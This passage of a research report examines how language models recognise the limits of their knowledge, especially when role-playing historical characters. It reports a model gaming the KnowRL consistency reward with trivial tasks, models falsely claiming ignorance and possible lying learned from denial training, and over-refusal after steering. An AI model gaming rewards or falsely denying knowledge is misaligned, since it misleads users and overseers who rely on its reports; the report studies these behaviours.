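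Kalai and colleagues tested a simple way to reduce errors on SimpleQA. The model answers twice, checks whether the two answers agree, and declines if they don't. The table shows results for questions that didn't mention the scoring. The shares of wrong answers are differences between rounded scores, so they could be off by a point.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct with the check | Wrong with the check |
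|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors for three of the models. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would leave it out. When the questions stated the scoring, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. Without it, the models were still badly overconfident. All four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering.

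Some role-play tests, including RoleKE-Bench and CHARM, have the opposite bias, because they never penalize needless doubt or refusal. In both fields, scoring should reflect how much harm each kind of mistake does.

The check would not stop a model playing Newton from explaining what a smartphone is. If the model explains it twice, the two explanations will agree and the check will let the answer through. Agreement between answers shows that the model knows something, which is when it can reveal more than the character should know.

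### Training a model to recognize its limits

In *Line of Duty*, Kale and Nadadur (2025) asked five models from 2024 to write tasks that they could do and tasks that they couldn't, with a reason for each impossible one. Each model then attempted its own tasks and could declare a task impossible. No model's later judgments matched its earlier ones more than 80% of the time.

This resembles the gap between boundary awareness and boundary compliance in role-play, because the model describes a limit and then doesn't keep to it. Mistral Large wrote tasks meant to be impossible because their context was missing or made no sense. When given these tasks, it declined for that kind of reason only 17% of the time. Otherwise it attempted the task or declined for a different reason. Models were also inconsistent on tasks about time, including what lay beyond their training data, with agreement ranging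 from 63% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 87% for Mistral Large.

*KnowRL* uses reinforcement learning to make these judgments more consistent. Kale and Dhami (2025), in *KnowRL*, have a model propose tasks that it thinks it can or can't do. The model then judges each task eight times, and the reward is the share of judgments that agree with the majority:

reward = (number of judgments in the majority) / 8.

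If the model judges a task possible six times and impossible twice, the reward is 0.75. The model soon exploited this by writing very simple or needlessly complicated tasks on which its judgments were sure to agree. The researchers therefore filtered out tasks that were too similar to earlier ones, badly formed, or obviously impossible for a text-only model, such as generating an image.

| Model | Consistency before | Consistency, best result | Score on SelfAware before | Score on SelfAware, best result |
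|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.6% | 43.1% | 56.1% | 63.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.2% | 48.3% | 62.2% | 68.3% |

Kale and Dhami report that Llama's consistency rose 28% relative to its starting score, or just under 10 percentage points. Both models still scored below 50% on consistency.

The reward also has a basic weakness because it doesn't depend on whether a judgment is correct. A model that wrongly declares a task possible eight times out of eight gets the full reward. Results on SelfAware, a benchmark of answerable and unanswerable questions, provide some outside evidence that the judgments improved. But SelfAware tests whether a model recognizes questions that nobody can answer, which is different from recognizing gaps in its own knowledge.

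The same reward would be risky in role-play. A model that always judged that Einstein could not have known about the bombing of London would be consistent but wrong, and training for consistency could make the error harder to remove.

Other researchers estimate a model's uncertainty from the probabilities it gives to possible words. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models*, use entropy, which is low when one word has nearly all the probability and high when many words are about equally likely. On three sets of questions, their method recognized between 57% and 78% of the unanswerable ones. Seven other methods recognized fewer than 43% in all but one of 21 comparisons, although most of them did better on answerable questions. Wang and Lu studied only small, old models.

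Low entropy could be misleading when a model plays Shakespeare. The model may be almost certain what a smartphone does, so a rule that let it answer whenever entropy was low would have it explain smartphones while in character as Shakespeare.

### Signals for known and unknown names

Some models have internal signals that show whether they recognize a name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found these signals in two sizes of Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

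The researchers first tested what each Gemma model could recall about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called a name known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got every fact wrong. They discarded the cases in between. They then looked for features that were active on one group but not the other, using the score

score = (share of known names on which the feature is active) − (share of unknown names on which it is active).

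A feature active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85, the difference between the two shares. Reversing the subtraction gives a second score, used to find features that are active more often on unknown names.

The best features worked for all four kinds of name. In the smaller Gemma model, one feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and the film *12 Angry Men*, while another was active on the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and *20 Angry Men*, a film that doesn't exist.

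These features also affect what the model does. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the feature for unknown names in the smaller Gemma model, it refused nearly every question, even about a famous basketball player. When they strengthened the feature for known names, it invented facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in the two larger models. Because the features they found in the version of Gemma that had only been pretrained also controlled refusals in the chat version, the researchers conclude that chat training reused an existing mechanism.

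A character could not rely on these signals, because they track what the model can recall. In the notation used for characters, Newton needs K(Newton, 1700), which is a different set. The table shows what one would expect if the signals stayed the same during role-play:

| Name in the question | Expected signal | What Newton should do |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Hooke, his scientific rival | Known | Answer |
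| Steve Jobs | Known | Show that he has never heard of him |
| A clerk at the Mint who appears in no book | Unknown | Talk about him, but stay vague |
| A singer who became famous after the model's training ended | Unknown | Show that he has never heard of her |

The signal would be right for Hooke and the singer. It would be wrong for Jobs, where it would allow the usual kind of leak, and for the clerk, where it would cause over-refusal.

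A developer might still strengthen the feature for unknown names whenever Newton hears a name he couldn't know. Ferrando and colleagues found that this feature interferes with the parts of the model that retrieve facts about a name. So the edit might stop the model from retrieving the fact, whereas an instruction only tells the model not to reveal it. But something else would have to determine which names Newton doesn't know. The reply might also be out of character, since the refusals the researchers counted included statements such as "I don't have access to real-time information."

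Researchers could also measure these features while a model plays Newton and someone mentions Steve Jobs, to find out whether the role changes what the model recognizes or only what it says.

### One rule for both limits

A single decision rule can combine the model's limits with the character's. The version here is only an illustration with invented costs. Let s be the probability that a question is within the character's knowledge, and let r be the probability that the model's answer would be right if it is. A correct answer within the character's knowledge earns 1 point, an error there costs b, and a leak costs a. Pleading ignorance earns nothing. The character should answer when

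sr − s(1 − r)b − (1 − s)a > 0.

The first term is the expected gain from a correct answer, the second is the expected cost of an error and the third is the expected cost of a leak. Suppose that an error costs 1 point and a leak costs 3, and that someone asks Newton these questions in 1700:

| Question | s | r | Value of answering | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What has Leibniz published on the calculus? | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 − 0.09 − 0.30 = 0.42 | Answer |
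| Will the comet of 1682 come back? | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.63 − 0.07 − 0.90 = −0.34 | Plead ignorance |
| What does a loaf of bread cost? | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.40 − 0.60 − 0 = −0.20 | Don't give a price |
| How do you charge a smartphone? | 0 | Any | 0 − 0 − 3 = −3 | Plead ignorance |

If the question is certainly within the character's knowledge, s is 1 and the rule becomes r > b/(1 + b), which is the threshold Kalai and colleagues derive for an ordinary assistant. If the model is certain to be right, r is 1 and the rule becomes s > a/(1 + a), so with these penalties the model has to be more than 75% sure that Newton would know. If r is 0.9, the threshold rises to about 79%.

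More knowledge of astronomy would not change the decision about the comet, because even if r rose to 1, the value of answering would be 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2. The model would need better information about Newton. If it recalled that Edmond Halley had written to him about the comet in 1695, s might rise to 0.9 or more and Newton could answer.

How much a leak matters depends on what the character is for. In a casual chat, where the penalty for a leak might be only 0.5, answering the question about the comet would be worth 0.63 − 0.07 − 0.15 = 0.41. A developer could state these penalties in the prompt, as Kalai and colleagues state the penalty in their questions. Their results suggest that a model would become more cautious as the penalties rose, but perhaps not cautious enough.

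The rule doesn't penalize needless pleas of ignorance, although they make a character worse. If it deducted 0.5 points for each one, answering the question about the comet would gain 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 points, raising its score to 0.01 and making it just worthwhile. The rule also counts every answer outside the character's knowledge as a leak, even a wrong one that reveals nothing.

A model's knowledge of its own limits doesn't determine what the character should say. If the model doesn't know what bread cost in Newton's time, its Newton shouldn't give a price, but he would still buy bread or pay someone who does. He could grumble that it costs more than it used to. It would be absurd for him to ask what bread is, though he would be right to ask that about a smartphone.

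To use the rule, a model would need calibrated estimates of both probabilities. The calibration studies described here measure something like r. Researchers could study s in a similar way by asking a model for the probability that Newton had heard of each of several hundred people, books and inventions, and comparing its estimates with historians' judgments. The model would also have to use its estimates when speaking as Newton, which many models failed to do in Han and colleagues' tests.

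### Does acting ignorant make a model less honest?

When a user asks a model to play Newton and it says it has never heard of smartphones, nobody is deceived. But a model trained on thousands of such denials might also start claiming not to know things it does know when it is not playing a character.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) suggests that training a model on a reply makes its default assistant more like the sort of character who would give that reply. In one of the paper's examples, a model must keep its instructions secret, and a user asks what they are. The assistant could claim not to know, or it could say that it can't reveal them. Both replies keep the secret, but the first is untrue, and the paper predicts that training on it would make the assistant more willing to lie. The paper presents this as a consequence of its view and reports no experiment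 on it.

The same view gives a reason not to worry about role-play. A child praised for playing a bully in a school play learns to act rather than to bully. Similarly, training a model to write insecure code can make it express a wish to harm people, but this effect disappears when the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain that writing insecure code on request shows only that the assistant follows instructions.

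By this reasoning, the training input should make the role clear. Ditto's training data includes a brief introduction of each character for this. A developer building a model for a single character might leave out the introduction, since the character never changes. The model would then learn to deny knowledge of computers with nothing to indicate that it was acting, which is closer to the case Marks and colleagues warn about.

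Marks and colleagues mention an experiment in which training a model to use archaic names for birds led it to state that the United States has 38 states, which was true in the late nineteenth century. So training on one old-fashioned habit can change what a model says about an unrelated subject. Training a model on period characters could have similar side effects, although this experiment taught the model archaic vocabulary rather than how to say that it doesn't know something.

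Of the training methods that Sturgeon and colleagues used to create characters, only Open Character Training clearly changed how a model treated modern facts. But when they tested whether the model would deny these facts, the prompt still told it to be the character, so the result doesn't show that it would deny them as an ordinary assistant.

Models trained on *RoleMRC*, which contains many refusals, kept most of their general knowledge. But the test of that knowledge was multiple choice, so it would not show whether the models had started claiming ignorance in conversation.

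These results suggest that ordinary role-play training carries a fairly small risk and that training meant to instill a whole worldview carries a larger one, but none of them measures honesty outside a role. Researchers could test this directly by training three copies of a model on dialogues with the same characters. In the first copy's dialogues, the characters would never say they don't know something. In the second copy's, they would say so often, always with the role stated. The third copy would get the same dialogues as the second, but without any mention of a role. Researchers could then have all three copies answer factual questions as ordinary assistants and count how often each falsely claims not to know. If Marks and colleagues are right, the third copy should do so most often.

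It may be hard to say whether a model is lying when it falsely denies knowing something. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to answer questions well but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate an Alice who pretends not to know about them, or it could switch to Bob whenever they come up. If it switches, neither character lies, but the user still gets a misleading answer.

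Role-playing models often behave more like Alice playing dumb than like Bob. The model playing Marie Curie, for example, went on to name the president it had claimed not to know, which Bob could not have done. A more deeply trained model might be closer to Bob, and Sturgeon and colleagues note that this would create a problem for lie detectors. If training changes what a model treats as true, the model can contradict itself in different contexts without lying, and a detector that assumes fixed beliefs would misjudge it.

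### Is the assistant a character too?

So far, this report has treated the assistant as the model speaking as itself. Marks and colleagues question this. In their view, a model learns during pretraining to simulate many kinds of people and characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The Assistant's "I don't know" would then also be something a character has learned to say. Developers do teach models to say it. Ferrando and colleagues quote a report from the makers of Gemma 2, who found that training on examples that encourage refusals made the model more factual.

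Studies of models' internals offer some support. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) maps the activations that correspond to different character types. According to Marks and colleagues' account, the default assistant lies at one end of a direction among these activations, close to helpful human professionals. Pushing the activations toward the other end seems to make models stop identifying as AI assistants. The same direction exists before any assistant training.

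*Many Are My Names* (2026) used sparse autoencoder features to compare the assistant with four role-play characters. At three depths in the model, the four characters shared 34, 30 and 12 of the features selected for study. The assistant shared 24, 20 and 9 of these, or roughly 70%. The model therefore seems to represent the assistant and the characters with largely the same features, although some of these may be common to any conversation.

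Assistants also make claims about themselves that fit a human character better than a language model. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our biology." A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. In a sense, these replies cross the assistant's own boundary, because they imply that it has a body.

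Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behavior their view explains. One of their experiments suggests that the assistant is more than one role among many, because its preferences affected what the model wrote as the user. They wrote a user's message telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it would get a dice problem if a coin landed heads and a request to help poison a city's water if it landed tails. The message broke off just before the result, and the model had to continue it in the user's voice. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the test, it usually favored the outcome that led to the task the assistant preferred, while the same model before assistant training gave both outcomes about equal probability.

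*Role-playing vs Self-modelling*, a forum post, argues that the assistant differs from other characters because the model gets evidence about it. The post responds to a debate between the philosopher David Chalmers and Jack Lindsey, a co-author of *The Persona Selection Model*. Chalmers holds that Claude "realizes" the assistant instead of playing it. Lindsey asks what the model is doing, in that case, when it continues a transcript in which John F. Kennedy gives his year of birth.

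The post argues that a model that took itself for Kennedy would soon run into contradictions. It couldn't call his wife or sign a check, but it could write in dozens of human and programming languages that Kennedy never learned. Most of what happens to a model that takes itself for an AI assistant fits that belief, because users send it requests and its code runs or fails. Its pretraining data also includes a great deal about language models, and it may be able to draw on its own internal states. The post accepts that some of the assistant's traits, such as its name, are arbitrary. But it predicts that developers would struggle to train a model on coding tasks and have it go on believing that it was a president in the 1960s, though it reports no attempt to do so.

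One commenter objects that the post conflates the model with the character. A model could have accurate beliefs about language models in general, including that they can simulate many characters, without identifying with any of those characters. Models can also be wrong about themselves, and sometimes mistake themselves for another company's model.

The two views can be reconciled for knowledge and ignorance, because an assistant's "I don't know" can be learned behavior and still reflect a real gap in the model's knowledge. In Gemma, chat training seems to have connected this reply to an existing signal for which names the model recognized. The model can also test itself, for example by answering a question twice and comparing the answers.

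A model playing Newton can't use its own uncertainty about the comet to decide whether he should say "I don't know." It can check how well it remembers his life, but to judge what he knew, it needs evidence about him, such as the date of Halley's letter.
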